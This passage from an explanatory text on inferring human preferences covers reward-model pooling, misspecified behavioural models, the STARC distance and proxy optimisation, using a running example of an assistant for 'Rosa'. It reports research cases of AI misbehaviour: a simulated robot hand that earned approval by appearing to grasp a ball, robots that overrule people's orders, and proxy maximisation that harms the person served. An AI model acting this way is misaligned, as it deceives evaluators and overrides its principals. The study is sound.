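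They also measured the effect of a hidden instruction in the Anthropic dataset. For half of its comparisons, people had chosen the more helpful answer, and for the other half the less harmful one. The researchers trained three reward models and tested them on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers:

| Training data | Preferred the harmful answer | Agreed with people about helpfulness |
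|---|---|---|
| Helpful half | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmless half | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both halves | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The combined model had no information about which instruction people had been following, and it scored the harmful answer higher on a quarter of these prompts. Training on the harmless half alone nearly eliminated such errors, but the resulting model judged helpfulness no better than chance.

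Later work found that the result can also depend on which options people happen to compare. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, give an example with two equally common types of people, who value three answers like this:

| Answer | First type | Second type | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 6 | 3 | 4.5 |
| Y | 1 | 9 | 5 |
| Z | 4 | 4 | 4 |

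If everyone follows the Boltzmann rule, Y beats X 50.2% of the time. But X beats Z 57.5% of the time, while Y beats Z 52.0% of the time. Suppose X and Y appear equally often as the alternative that people compare an answer with. If Z is the alternative 2% of the time, the trained model ranks Y first. If Z is the alternative 4% of the time, it ranks X first, although nobody's preferences have changed. This happens even with infinite data.

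Pooling can also favour an answer that no one strongly prefers. In another of their examples, a third of people strongly prefer long summaries, a third strongly prefer short ones, and a third slightly prefer medium ones. Long and short summaries each have an average value of 1.33, and medium ones have a value of 1, but the medium summary is chosen over each of the others slightly more than half the time. Under the Boltzmann rule, people who value one answer 1 unit more than another choose it 73% of the time, and a lead of 3 units raises this only to 95%. The medium summary is therefore chosen over the short one 73% of the time by two of the groups and 5% of the time by the third, or 50.3% overall, and the same is true against the long one.

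Shirali and colleagues analysed direct preference optimisation, a method that trains a chatbot on comparisons without a separate reward model, but note that similar results hold for methods that use one. They also proved that no method can learn from anonymous comparisons alone to rank options by their average value, including when people choose noisily. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) accordingly describes the result of pooling as a product of the sampling and training methods rather than a neutral human preference.

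Researchers have proposed several ways to recover what pooling loses. According to *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), one proposal is to give people three possible responses instead of two. *Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (2024) looks for behaviour that can't be changed to suit one group better without making it worse for another. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) trains a single model to infer a new person's reward function from a few of their comparisons. The model represents each person by a set of weights on the same known features, so it allows for people who weight those features differently. But if someone cares about something that isn't among the features, the weights inferred for them can be wrong, just as Rosa's weight on speed was.

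### Which errors more data can reveal

More ratings of the same routes would make the assistant more certain that Rosa's weight on speed is −0.6. But if she rated each route several times, the assistant could distinguish chance variation from the effect of a missing variable. If two routes are equally fast, and she always rates one about 7 and the other about 4, she must care about something besides speed, though the assistant can't tell what. If safety depended exactly on speed, equally fast routes would be equally safe, so their ratings would not differ in this way.

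The assistant would learn more from situations in which its explanations predict different behaviour. It could learn more about whether Rosa likes speed from ten routes that are both fast and safe than from 10,000 ordinary ones. Someone who wanted a drink will probably stay at home once they know the café is closed, while someone who wanted a walk will go anyway. A short-cut on day 50 would distinguish a person who enjoys boring work from one who is putting up with it. Such situations may be rare in ordinary records, because people avoid dangerous routes and short-cuts don't often appear. The assistant can sometimes create one with little effort, by telling the person about the café or asking about an imaginary short-cut, instead of waiting for its own advice to go wrong.

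When judgements are pooled, it helps to know which ones came from the same person. Shirali and colleagues showed that pairing each comparison with another by the same person is enough to estimate how much people differ, and so correct part of the error. In the college chatbot example, the company could learn from a record of family income that poorer students want to see the information, but not whether it is worth 2 or 20 to them. It would have to ask them, and then decide how to compare their answers with those of the students who find the information a nuisance.

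## How accurate a model of a person must be

No behavioural model of Rosa will be perfect, so it matters whether small errors in the model cause only small errors in the preferences her assistant infers. Suppose the assistant uses the Boltzmann rule with β = 1, and Rosa is indifferent between the bicycle and the bus. The rule predicts that she will cycle on 50% of mornings, but she cycles on 51%. The assistant infers that Rosa values the bicycle ln(51/49), or about 0.04 units, more than the bus, which is nearly right.

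Now suppose the bicycle is worth 5 units more to her. The rule predicts that she will cycle on 99.3% of mornings, but she cycles on 98.3% because she sometimes leaves her bicycle lock key at the office. The assistant therefore infers a gap of 4.1 units. The model is again wrong by one percentage point, but the error in the inferred preference is more than 20 times as large as before.

### A small error with a large effect

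Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, ask whether anything limits such errors. They assume that the learner knows the form of the reward function but not one or more numbers in it, called θ (theta). In the example, θ is the gap between bicycle and bus. The learner estimates θ by maximum likelihood, and they measure the error as the squared distance between the estimate and the true θ.

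The error in the behavioural model is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the person's real policy and the assumed one. The worst-case divergence is its largest value across all situations and all values of θ. The weighted divergence is its average over the situations the person actually encounters, with θ at its true value. A model that is badly wrong about icy mornings has a large worst-case divergence, but its weighted divergence may be small if ice is rare.

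Their first theorem is a negative result that holds for every task with continuous actions, every assumed model and every set of observed actions. However small a worst-case divergence we allow, there is a possible person who stays within it and for whom the observed actions are the most likely, but whose true θ is far from the inferred one. The squared error is more than half the largest error that the range of θ allows.

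They illustrate this with a single action, a number between 0 and 1. Suppose the number is a setting on Rosa's heating dial and θ, also between 0 and 1, is how warm she likes her flat. The reward for setting *a* is

*a*^θ × (1 − *a*)^(1 − θ)

so a person with θ near 1 prefers high settings and a person with θ near 0 prefers low ones. Rosa sets the dial to 0.99, and the assistant infers from the Boltzmann rule that she likes as much heat as possible.

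But suppose people who love the cold, with θ below 0.001, are a billion times as likely as the rule predicts to choose a setting in one interval around 0.99. If the interval is a trillionth of the dial wide, they still choose it only about six times in 10,000, and the divergence is only about 0.01. Yet to anyone who knew about this habit, a setting inside the interval would be overwhelming evidence that Rosa loves the cold. A narrower interval would make the divergence even smaller without weakening that evidence.

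Hong and colleagues don't expect to meet such people. The proof builds the habit around the exact actions in the data, and a real habit would probably affect nearby settings too. The observed setting also isn't typical of the person, who usually chooses something outside the interval. Still, the theorem shows that a small divergence isn't enough for a guarantee, so any guarantee needs a further assumption about how people behave.

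### A condition that gives a guarantee

Under one such assumption, Hong and colleagues prove that

average of (inferred θ − true θ)² ≤ (2/*c*) × weighted divergence

where the average is over the sets of data that the person might produce. The theorem leaves out ordinary sampling error, because it assumes that a correct model would recover θ exactly from the same data.

The constant *c* comes from a condition called strong log-concavity. If we plot the logarithm of any action's probability in any situation against θ, the condition requires the curve to bend downwards everywhere with a curvature of at least *c*, so it has no flat stretches and no second peak.

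With plenty of data, the model fits best at the inferred θ, and its fit worsens by at least *c*/2 times the squared distance from that point. At the true θ, the model fits worse than a perfect model by exactly the weighted divergence. No θ can fit better than a perfect model, so moving from the inferred θ to the true one can worsen the fit by at most that divergence, which limits how far apart they can be. This argument needs the condition only for the assumed model, which its designers can examine, although Hong and colleagues assume it for the real person as well.

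For a choice between two options under the Boltzmann rule with β = 1, the curvature is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability of cycling. If the assistant knows that the gap lies between −1 and 1, *c* is about 0.2, and the error is at most 10 times the divergence. If the gap can be between −5 and 5, *c* is 0.0066, and the multiplier is about 300. In the example with the forgotten key, the divergence is 0.0053, so the theorem limits the typical error to about 1.3 units. The actual error was 0.9. If the gap could be any size, *c* would be zero and the theorem would give no guarantee.

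Even a simple navigation task can violate this condition. In one that Hong and colleagues found, moving up is the best action if θ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. This may seem unnatural, since someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla won't switch to vanilla when chocolate becomes more rewarding. Rosa's choices could follow a similar pattern. She takes the bus if she doesn't care about exercise, cycles if she cares somewhat, and takes the bus again if she cares a great deal, because the bus stops at a gym. Her bus trips then fit two very different values of θ about equally well, and a small error in the model can determine which one the assistant infers.

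Hong and colleagues also derive limits on the divergence for two common mistakes. The assistant may assume the wrong discount factor, which is how much a reward counts for if it comes one step later. With a discount factor of 0.98, a reward of 100 on the next step is worth 98 now. The assistant may also be wrong about what the person believes their actions will lead to. In both cases, the divergence is at most proportional to the size of the mistake.

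However, the constants of proportionality can be very large. With five actions, rewards of at most 1, and discount factors of 0.97 and 0.98, the limit on the divergence is about 167. A model with that divergence would typically underestimate the probability of the person's actual choice by a factor of about 10^72. The real divergence may be far smaller, but the limit is too high to be useful in this case.

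### Tests with simulated people and real ones

Hong and colleagues tested how large the errors are for more ordinary biases. In one set of tests, a simulated person moved around a small grid towards a goal worth 3 points. They could instead stop at a nearer square worth 1 point, and had to avoid getting trapped in lava. Each move had a 30% chance of going in the wrong direction. The learner had to infer the goal's value, given that it was between 1 and 4. Some simulated people underestimated the risk of going the wrong way, so they headed for the goal when the nearer square was the safer choice. Others gave too little weight to later rewards and stopped at the nearer square too readily.

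The other tests used Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. θ was the pad's horizontal position. The researchers simulated players who misjudged how strongly their engines would push the craft sideways, and players who were still learning the game. In both sets of tests, when the divergence was small, the error in θ was also small.

They then collected games from 10 people and trained a program to imitate their play. The players tended to underestimate gravity and often crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers used the program as the player and gave the learner a series of behavioural models, ranging from one of a nearly perfect player to one identical to the program. The closer the model was to the program, the more accurately the learner inferred the pad's position.

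These results make it less likely that ordinary biases cause disasters in simple tasks. But each task had only one unknown number, and the researchers improved the human model by gradually mixing in more of the correct policy. Such a mixture is unlikely to contain an error as peculiar as the heating habit. Designers who don't know the correct policy may also improve their model in some ways while making it worse in others.

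### Getting the ranking right

An assistant that recommends a route doesn't need the exact numbers in Rosa's reward function if it ranks her options correctly. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, asked when a wrong behavioural model still leads to the right ranking. They call a model robust to a given error if a learner that uses it is guaranteed to infer a reward function equivalent to the true one. Under their weaker definition, two reward functions are equivalent if they have the same best policies. Under the stricter one, they must rank all policies in the same order.

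The Boltzmann rule does well by the first standard. A learner that uses this rule will correctly identify the best policies for anyone who takes every action with some probability and takes the best actions most often. Someone who chooses the best of four options 40% of the time, and each of the others 20% of the time, meets this condition. The smoker who would rather stop doesn't meet it, and neither does Alice, who puts off her paper on eight days out of nine. A learner that assumes people always choose the best action isn't robust to any error.

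By the stricter standard, the Boltzmann rule is robust only to a wrong value of β. As in the first example with Rosa, a wrong β multiplies all the inferred preferences by the same number, which doesn't change their order. But this holds only if β is the same for all her decisions. If she chooses more carefully at weekends, her weekend preferences will look too strong compared with the others. The assistant will still identify the best policy but may rank imperfect ones wrongly.

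Skalse and Abate also found that almost no reasonable model is robust to a wrong discount factor or to wrong assumptions about the effects of actions. In 2023 they thought the inferred ranking would presumably be similar to the true one if these assumptions were nearly right. To check, they needed a way to measure how different two rankings are.

### The STARC distance

The squared distance that Hong and colleagues used doesn't measure whether a learner ranks options correctly. Suppose Rosa's values for the bicycle and the bus are 1 and −1. A learner that infers 10 and −10 is far off but ranks the two options correctly. If her values are 0.01 and −0.01, a learner that infers −0.01 and 0.01 is very close but ranks them in the wrong order.

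Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, instead use the STARC distance, which Skalse and other colleagues had introduced in 2023. We calculate it in three steps:

1. Remove from each reward function everything that has no effect on how it ranks policies, such as a constant added to every reward.
2. Divide the result by its length, so that only the proportions between rewards matter.
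3. Take half the ordinary distance between the two results.

The distance between two reward functions is 0 if they rank all policies in the same order and 1 if they rank them in the opposite order. For most pairs it is close to 0.5, which indicates that the two are more or less unrelated.

A small STARC distance also limits the harm from acting on the wrong reward function. Suppose the inferred reward function ranks plan B at least as high as plan A. By the true reward function, switching from A to B then costs at most

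*U* × (value of the best plan − value of the worst plan) × STARC distance

where *U* is a constant. There is a similar lower limit on the worst possible cost, so a large distance means that some switch which looks like an improvement would do substantial harm.

Skalse and Abate call a behavioural model ε-robust to an error if the inferred reward function is always within a distance ε of the true one, whatever reward function the person might have. The same bound must hold when the model is correct, and the person must never do anything that the model treats as impossible.

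### Small changes in behaviour

A model can tolerate small changes in a person's behaviour only if very different reward functions always lead to clearly different behaviour. Skalse and Abate proved that this is true of no continuous behavioural model, meaning one in which a small change in rewards causes only a small change in behaviour. Under the Boltzmann rule, which is continuous, Rosa cycles on 50.25% of mornings if the bicycle is worth 0.01 more to her than the bus, and on 49.75% if it is worth 0.01 less. These policies are almost the same, but the STARC distance between the reward functions is 1.

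Excluding reward functions with very small numbers doesn't solve the problem, because Rosa's values could be 7.01 and 7.00, or 7.00 and 7.01. She is nearly indifferent in both cases, so the wrong choice would seem to leave her only 0.01 worse off. But a larger mistake can go unnoticed when preferences are strong. Suppose the bicycle is worth 10 to her, the bus 3 and walking 0. By the Boltzmann rule, she takes the bus about once in 1,000 mornings and almost never walks. Now suppose that she walks on two mornings in 1,000, because she gets a puncture when there is no bus. The assistant infers that walking is worth 3.8.

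The STARC distance is only about 0.2, because the assistant still ranks the bicycle far above the others. But when the bicycle is being repaired, the assistant will tell her to walk, although she would prefer the bus by 3 units. A model that is wrong about two mornings in 1,000 is accurate enough for an ordinary day but not for a day when her usual choice isn't available.

### Wrong discount factors and wrong beliefs

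Skalse and Abate showed in 2024 that if a learner considers every possible reward function and assumes the wrong discount factor, it can't guarantee a STARC distance below 0.5, however small the mistake. This applies to the Boltzmann rule and nearly any other model in which people discount by a constant factor.

For example, suppose Rosa can leave her bicycle at a repair shop, which is a nuisance now but a benefit next week. Her discount factor is 0.98 a week, but the assistant assumes it is 0.99. Doing nothing is worth 0.

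| Reward function | Now | Next week | Total at 0.98 | Total at 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rosa's own | −98.5 | +100 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| First possible inference | −0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Second possible inference | +98.5 | −100 | +0.5 | −0.5 |

Rosa values the repair at −0.5, so she tends not to go. Both inferences also give the repair a value of −0.5 at the discount factor the assistant assumes, so both explain her behaviour perfectly. But if the assistant makes the second inference and later learns her true discount factor, it will recommend the repair, which she doesn't want. It will also think she enjoys visiting the shop and dislikes having a working bicycle.

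This reversal requires rewards about 200 times as large as the difference between the two choices. If the assistant could assume that no reward next week was larger than 10, the mistake about discounting would change each total by at most 0.1, too little to reverse a difference of 0.5. Skalse and Abate agree that limiting the possible reward functions might avoid some of their negative results, but the true reward function must be among those that remain.

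Errors in the discount factor also matter more over longer periods. Suppose Rosa turns down a training course that would make her 5 units worse off now and bring a benefit of 10 units after 50 weeks. At a weekly discount factor of 0.98, the benefit is worth only 3.6 now, so refusing makes sense. At 0.99, it would be worth 6.1. An assistant that assumes 0.99 and thinks she chose rationally will conclude that the benefit is worth less than 8.3 to her. The assistant undervalues something she wants, even though no reward in this example is unusually large.

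Similar mistakes occur when the learner is wrong about what actions lead to. In one of Skalse and Abate's examples, a person moves around a slippery grid, and trying to move right is equally likely to take them straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right. One reward function could give 1 point for each of these moves, and another could give −1 for going straight right and 2 for each diagonal. Both average 1 point, so the person would behave the same way with either. If the ground were not slippery, moving right would earn 1 point under the first and lose 1 point under the second. A learner that is wrong about how slippery the ground is can therefore confuse reward functions that lead to opposite behaviour.

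### Where the results conflict

Skalse and Abate make three objections to the work of Hong and colleagues. First, the squared distance can be small even when the ranking is reversed. Second, in most real cases, no single reward function fits the data best. Third, Hong and colleagues mostly don't examine strong log-concavity, so it isn't clear when to expect it to hold. Hong and colleagues list the first two among their own limitations, and warn that relying on their guarantee when log-concavity fails could lead to catastrophically bad inferences without anyone noticing.

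The two papers' results on discount factors can both be right, although they seem to conflict, because their theorems never apply to the same case. According to Hong and colleagues, the error in θ is at most proportional to the mistake about the discount factor, while Skalse and Abate conclude that no mistake is small enough to be safe. If the assistant considers every possible pair of rewards for the repair, infinitely many pairs fit Rosa's behaviour equally well. These pairs form a line along which the fit is flat, so *c* is zero and Hong and colleagues' theorem gives no guarantee. If the assistant already knows that the benefit is worth 100 and has to infer only the nuisance, Skalse and Abate's theorem doesn't apply. The assistant then infers −99.5 instead of −98.5, an error of about 1%, and correctly concludes that Rosa doesn't want the repair.

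The papers measure different things when they study small changes in behaviour. If a learner infers values of 7.00 and 7.01 when the true values are 7.01 and 7.00, the squared error is only 0.0002 because the inferred values are nearly right, but the STARC distance is 1 because their order is wrong. To judge how much the mistake matters, we also need to know that the wrong choice leaves Rosa 0.01 worse off.

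The remaining disagreement is about what to expect in practice. Hong and colleagues think the bad cases are contrived and that better human models will generally lead to better inferences. Skalse and Abate think it will be very difficult to guarantee reliable inferences about real people. Their definition of robustness counts a model as a failure if it goes wrong for a single reward function, however unlikely, but they suggest applying the definition only to a set of likely reward functions. If the true reward function has a 95% chance of being in the set, the learner always picks from the set, and the model is robust within it, then the guarantee holds with at least 95% probability. But someone still has to decide which reward functions are likely, and they can't do that from behaviour alone.

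### Low average error and bad policies

Even when an inferred reward function is accurate on average, a machine that acts on it may choose a bad policy. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri et al.) examines this problem, which arises because we measure the average error on what people have done so far, and the machine may do something else.

Suppose Rosa has three routes to work. The main road is worth 10 to her, the back streets 8, and a short cut across a frozen canal −80. The assistant has learned the first two values exactly but estimates the canal's at 20. Rosa has taken the canal once in 10,000 trips, so the assistant's average error over those trips is 100/10,000, or 0.01. But it recommends the canal every morning, and each time she follows this advice she is 90 units worse off than on the main road.

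A low enough average error would rule this out. If the average were below 0.0005, the error for a route she takes once in 10,000 trips could be at most 5, so the canal would score no more than −75. The rarer an option is in the data, the lower the average error has to be, and for an option that never appears, no average error is low enough. The STARC distance doesn't depend on how often she takes each route. For these three routes it is 0.996, close to the maximum of 1, so it would reveal the problem. But we can calculate it here only because we know the true values. With a real person, the designers would have to find out how she feels about the canal before the assistant recommended it.

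### What the evaluator believes

People's judgements of what an AI system has done depend on what they believe happened. In an early experiment, people watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball but appeared to have grasped it, and people approved. A learner that assumes they saw correctly will infer that they like the hand to be in front of the ball.

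Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose modelling the evaluator's beliefs. They describe each event by a list of features, such as whether the hand grasped the ball. The evaluator gives every feature a value and rates a video by adding up the values of the features they believe are present. If the learner has a correct model of what the evaluator believed, it can attribute the evaluator's approval to grasping.

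Suppose there are two features, grasping the ball and damaging the table. An evaluator gives 5 points to a video in which they believe the robot grasped the ball without damage, and 2 points to one in which they believe it did both. The learner can infer that grasping is worth 5 and damage −3, and therefore that damage without a grasp is worth −3, although the evaluator has never seen this happen. But if the camera never shows the table and the evaluator always assumes it is undamaged, any value for damage will fit the ratings.

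Lang and Forré call a belief model complete if the ratings leave no such ambiguity about the value of anything that can happen. They prove that a model is complete if every possible combination of features is a weighted sum of combinations that the evaluator believed they saw. In the example, damage without a grasp is the second combination minus the first.

No one has a full list of the features that people use, so Lang and Forré also ask when a different belief model can replace the true one. In their terms, a model covers the true one if it can represent every set of values and ratings that is compatible with the true one. If a covering model is also complete, the learner can use it to infer the correct values. Suppose the learner records scratches and dents separately, while the evaluator thinks only of damage and counts a dent as twice as bad as a scratch. The learner can represent the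 same values by scoring each scratch −3 and each dent −6.

A model with many features is more likely to cover the way a person thinks, but it is harder to make complete. To learn separate values for scratches and dents, the learner needs ratings of videos in which the evaluator believes they occurred in different proportions. It could need fewer ratings if it started with the information that a dent counts twice as much as a scratch.

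The learner also has to know what the evaluator believed about each video. Its features can differ from the evaluator's only if a linear formula translates one set into the other, and the formula has to give the right beliefs for every video. If the evaluator thought the robot had grasped the ball but is modelled as knowing it hadn't, extra features won't correct the mistake. Lang and Forré suggest, but haven't tested, that large AI models could supply both the features and the beliefs. Their reason is that researchers have already found linear translations from the internal workings of language models to concepts people understand. Their theorems assume that evaluators give exact ratings, and don't show how much small errors in the modelled beliefs would matter.

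### Accuracy for a particular decision

A rough behavioural model can be enough to reserve Rosa a seat, even if its β is wrong, as long as she most often takes the option she prefers. The designers can check how well the assistant predicts her choices, but they have to assume that her most frequent choice is the one she prefers, unlike the smoker's.

If her bicycle is away for repair, the assistant also needs to know how she ranks options she rarely takes. It could learn this from a few mornings when she has to choose between the bus and walking. To advise her about the training course, it needs to know how much she cares about benefits a year away, and what she expected the course to lead to when she turned it down. Her daily commute provides almost no evidence about either. The assistant could ask her what she expected, and offer her other choices between smaller benefits now and larger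 ones later. If discount factors of 0.98 and 0.99 both fit her answers but lead to different advice, its model isn't yet accurate enough for that decision.

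## What an incomplete model costs, and how to work with one

An assistant whose model of Rosa's preferences leaves out something she cares about may help her for years, then do serious harm once it controls more of her life. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) worked out when such harm is certain. In their model, the world has several attributes, and a person wants more of each but can't have unlimited amounts of them all. A robot is given a proxy for the person's preferences that increases with some attributes and leaves out at least one. The robot then changes the world step by step until the proxy is as high as it can go.

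Suppose Rosa has four free hours each evening for exercise, Spanish practice, friends and rest. The value of an evening to her is the sum of the natural logarithms of the hours she spends on each, so the first few minutes of an activity matter most. Her assistant plans her evenings using a proxy that adds only the logarithms for exercise and Spanish, which her phone can measure.

| Hours each for friends and rest | Hours each for exercise and Spanish | Proxy | True value |
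|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.5 | −1.39 | −0.58 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.81 | −0.58 |
| 0.1 | 1.9 | 1.28 | −3.32 |
| 0.01 | 1.99 | 1.38 | −7.83 |

At first the assistant helps. When Rosa has half an hour of exercise and an hour and a half with friends, an extra minute of exercise is worth three times as much to her as an extra minute with friends. Her best evening has an hour of each. After that, every further minute the assistant moves makes her worse off, but the proxy keeps rising. The last step in the table adds only 0.09 to the proxy and leaves her 4.5 units worse off.

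Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that, under certain conditions, this decline has no limit. A robot that fully optimises an incomplete proxy will end up below any given level of true value, whichever attributes the proxy includes and however it weights them.

In the example, the proof starts with the evenings worth at least −3.32 to Rosa. Of these, the one with the highest proxy score has 1.9 hours each of exercise and Spanish, so any evening with a higher score is worth less than −3.32 to her. The assistant can still raise the score by moving another minute from friends to exercise, so if it keeps raising the score it will reach such an evening. The same argument works for any other level of value.

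The main condition is that, for every level of value, the possible states worth at least that much form a closed and bounded (compact) set. Loosely, pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. At least one ignored attribute must also be able to fall low enough. Rosa can't spend less than zero hours with friends, but the logarithm of those hours falls without limit as they approach zero, which has the same effect.

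### When the harm is smaller

The loss in Rosa's evenings depends on her valuing each extra hour of an activity less than the one before. If every hour of every activity were worth 1 unit to her, all her evenings would be worth 4 units, and the assistant could do no harm by moving time between activities.

The same effect can occur without falling value if each further increase uses up more resources. In an example from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, a website's recommendations affect advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The true value is the sum of the four, but the sum of their squares can't exceed 100, so the higher one is, the more of that limit a further increase uses up. If none can fall below zero, the best result is 5 of each, for a total of 20. A system that maximises only revenue and engagement raises both to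 about 7.1 and cuts the others to zero, for a total of 14.1.

The loss also depends on the activities competing for time. If the assistant freed up time by doing Rosa's chores, exercise and Spanish could each rise from 1 hour to 1.9 while friends and rest stayed at 1, and the value of her evening would rise from 0 to 1.28. A minimum for the ignored activities would also limit the loss. If Rosa's friends always insisted on half an hour and she always rested for half an hour, the value of her evening could not fall below −0.58.

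The assistant could also stop early. If it starts with 1.5 hours each for friends and rest, Rosa gains as long as it stops before each falls to 0.5 hours. But if it starts from her best evening, moving even one minute makes her worse off. It can't tell from the proxy when to stop, because the proxy is still rising. The theorem doesn't help either, because it describes what eventually happens without estimating how soon.

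Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, consider limiting the capability of systems whose fixed objectives score outcomes rather than actions. A humanoid robot controlled by a random neural network would probably fall over and stay there, which is useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot that maximised a random score for its camera images might rearrange the world into something unrecognisable. Marklund et al. count a result as catastrophic if it falls below a threshold set between the performance levels of these two robots.

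Under their conditions, a sufficiently capable system will cause a catastrophe unless its objective contains impractically many bits of information about what people want. But the same kind of system produces valuable results with the right limit on its capabilities. Designers would still have to find that limit, and they couldn't tell from a rising proxy score when they had passed it.

### Too few variables or too many

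If designers aren't sure whether a variable matters, it is usually safer to include it. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) simulated a robot that receives an order from a person at each step and decides whether to follow it. The person knows what they want, but their orders follow the noisy-choice rule, so they sometimes order the wrong action. The robot estimates from the orders how much the person cares about each feature of an action, then does what seems best for them.

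With the right list of features, the robot eventually does better than one that always obeys, because it can correct the person's mistakes. When the researchers added features that didn't matter to the person, the robot still beat the obedient one and eventually did as well as possible, since it could learn to give the extra features no weight. When they removed features that did matter, it sometimes did worse than if it had obeyed.

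The robot also disobeyed too often when features were missing. Suppose Rosa can take a route of 20, 30 or 40 minutes, and asks her assistant for the 30-minute one because it passes a bakery. The assistant knows only how long each route takes, so it expects her to choose the shortest route if she likes short trips and the longest if she likes long ones. Neither preference explains her choice, so the assistant assumes she has made a mistake and overrules her.

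If the assistant had a variable for bakeries, it could explain Rosa's instruction and would follow it. Even an irrelevant variable might be enough. For example, if the assistant also counted traffic lights and the 30-minute route had the fewest, it could suppose that she disliked them. Its explanation would be wrong, but she would get to the bakery.

Extra variables do mean that the robot needs more orders to estimate the weights. Milli and colleagues also generated their features at random, so an extra feature had no systematic connection with the ones that mattered. If, instead, all the routes past bakeries had few traffic lights, the assistant could keep inferring, until the bakery closed, that Rosa disliked traffic lights.

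The researchers also used unexplained orders to decide when the robot should defer. A robot that uses maximum likelihood can usually find feature weights that make any single order the best choice. The modified robot therefore obeys every order in the first ten rounds and checks how often it could find such weights for that order alone. If it often can't, its list of features is probably incomplete, and it continues to obey. In the simulations, the modified robot did better than the original when features were missing, and just as well when none were.

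This test becomes less useful as the list grows, because a robot with many features can explain almost any single order, even if the feature that matters is missing. Obedience also isn't always safe. In an example from Milli and colleagues, a self-driving car should let its owner take over when it is going too fast in the snow, but shouldn't let a child switch to manual driving by accident.

### Noticing that nothing fits

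Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, had a robot estimate how well its model explained people's actions. Designers usually fix β, the number in the noisy-choice rule for how reliably people follow their preferences, but this robot inferred β together with the weights that represent those preferences. A high β fits best when some set of weights explains a person's actions well, and a low β fits best when the actions look almost random under every set. Only the product of β and the weights affects the predictions, so the researchers fixed the overall size of the weights.

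In one experiment, 12 people guided a robot arm as it carried a cup of coffee from a shelf to a table. The robot considered three features: the efficiency of the movement, the distance from the table and the distance from a laptop. When people tried to keep the coffee away from the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations gave the robot high confidence in the right explanation. When they tried to keep it away from their own bodies, which wasn't one of the features, the robot had low confidence in every explanation.

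However, the method sometimes failed when the person started in a different position. Some of the paths that avoided the person now avoided the laptop too, and the robot became confident that the laptop was what mattered. This is like the omitted-variable bias that led Rosa's assistant to conclude that she disliked speed. Because the wrong explanation fits the demonstrations, the robot has no evidence that it is wrong. Other people's demonstrations avoided their bodies but not the laptop, and combining all 12 demonstrations lowered the robot's confidence.

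The robot could also have low confidence when its model was missing nothing. When people tried to keep the cup close to the table, most lowered it gradually, but the robot's formula implied that they should bring it straight down. A single demonstration therefore appeared to fit the model poorly, though all 12 together led the robot to the right answer.

People can also correct a robot by pushing it while it moves. The robot compares each push with the gentlest one that would have changed the features in its model by the same amount. Pushing the arm straight down brings it closer to the table efficiently. If someone pushes mostly sideways and the arm ends up slightly lower, they probably wanted something else, so the robot should learn little about the table from that push.

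In a study with 12 more people, this method significantly reduced regret when people were correcting something the robot had no feature for. It made no significant difference when the robot had the feature. But participants didn't rate the robot significantly higher for completing the task or understanding what they wanted. This isn't surprising, because the robot had learned to disregard corrections its features couldn't explain, without learning what those corrections meant.

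Bobu and colleagues suggest that in some settings a robot could dismiss such corrections and carry on with its task, but Milli and colleagues recommend obedience when features are missing. An assistant can often combine the two ideas by following an order without drawing general conclusions from it. For example, it could send Rosa along the 30-minute route today without deciding that she likes longer trips.

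### Asking and keeping explanations open

The robot could also stop and ask for clarification, but it may not learn much if it assumes people already know exactly what they want. *Learning "known" information when the information is not actually known* describes a person who tells an AI they want money and says yes when it asks whether they are sure. An AI that assumes people know their own reward function has no reason to ask anything else, so it pursues only money.

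The person may instead have given a simplified answer that only makes sense in ordinary situations. An AI that allowed for this would ask about unusual ones, such as having a lot of money but nothing to buy, and being despised by everyone. In ordinary life, money comes with many other things that people value, and hypothetical questions can separate them.

An assistant can find useful questions by keeping several explanations open. Suppose it has variables for both speed and safety, and the same three pairs of weights as before fit Rosa's ratings of her old routes equally well. The city then makes all routes equally safe, and the explanations disagree about whether she should take the faster main road or the slower back streets:

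| Weights on speed and safety | Value of main road | Value of back streets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | +1 | −1 |
| −0.6 and 0 | −0.6 | +0.6 |
| 0 and 0.75 | 0 | 0 |

If the assistant thinks the explanations are equally likely, the main road has an expected value of 0.13. If it asks Rosa first and learns which explanation is right, it can choose the better road, and the expected value rises to 0.53. Her answer is therefore worth 0.4 units on the first trip alone, and asking makes sense if the question bothers her less than that.

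This method won't produce the right question if all the explanations leave out the same thing. An assistant that knows only about travel time will ask Rosa whether she prefers short trips or long ones, and neither answer will reveal the bakery. If her choice fits none of its explanations, the assistant should ask her why she made that choice.

### Changing the proxy

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell recommend updating the proxy as circumstances change. Suppose Rosa's assistant can count only two activities at a time, but she can tell it which two. The researchers define an attribute's sensitivity as the value of a small increase in it, divided by the amount of the shared resource that the increase uses. In the evening example, sensitivity is 1 divided by the hours spent, so half an hour of exercise has a sensitivity of 2 and an hour and a half of rest has a sensitivity of 0.67.

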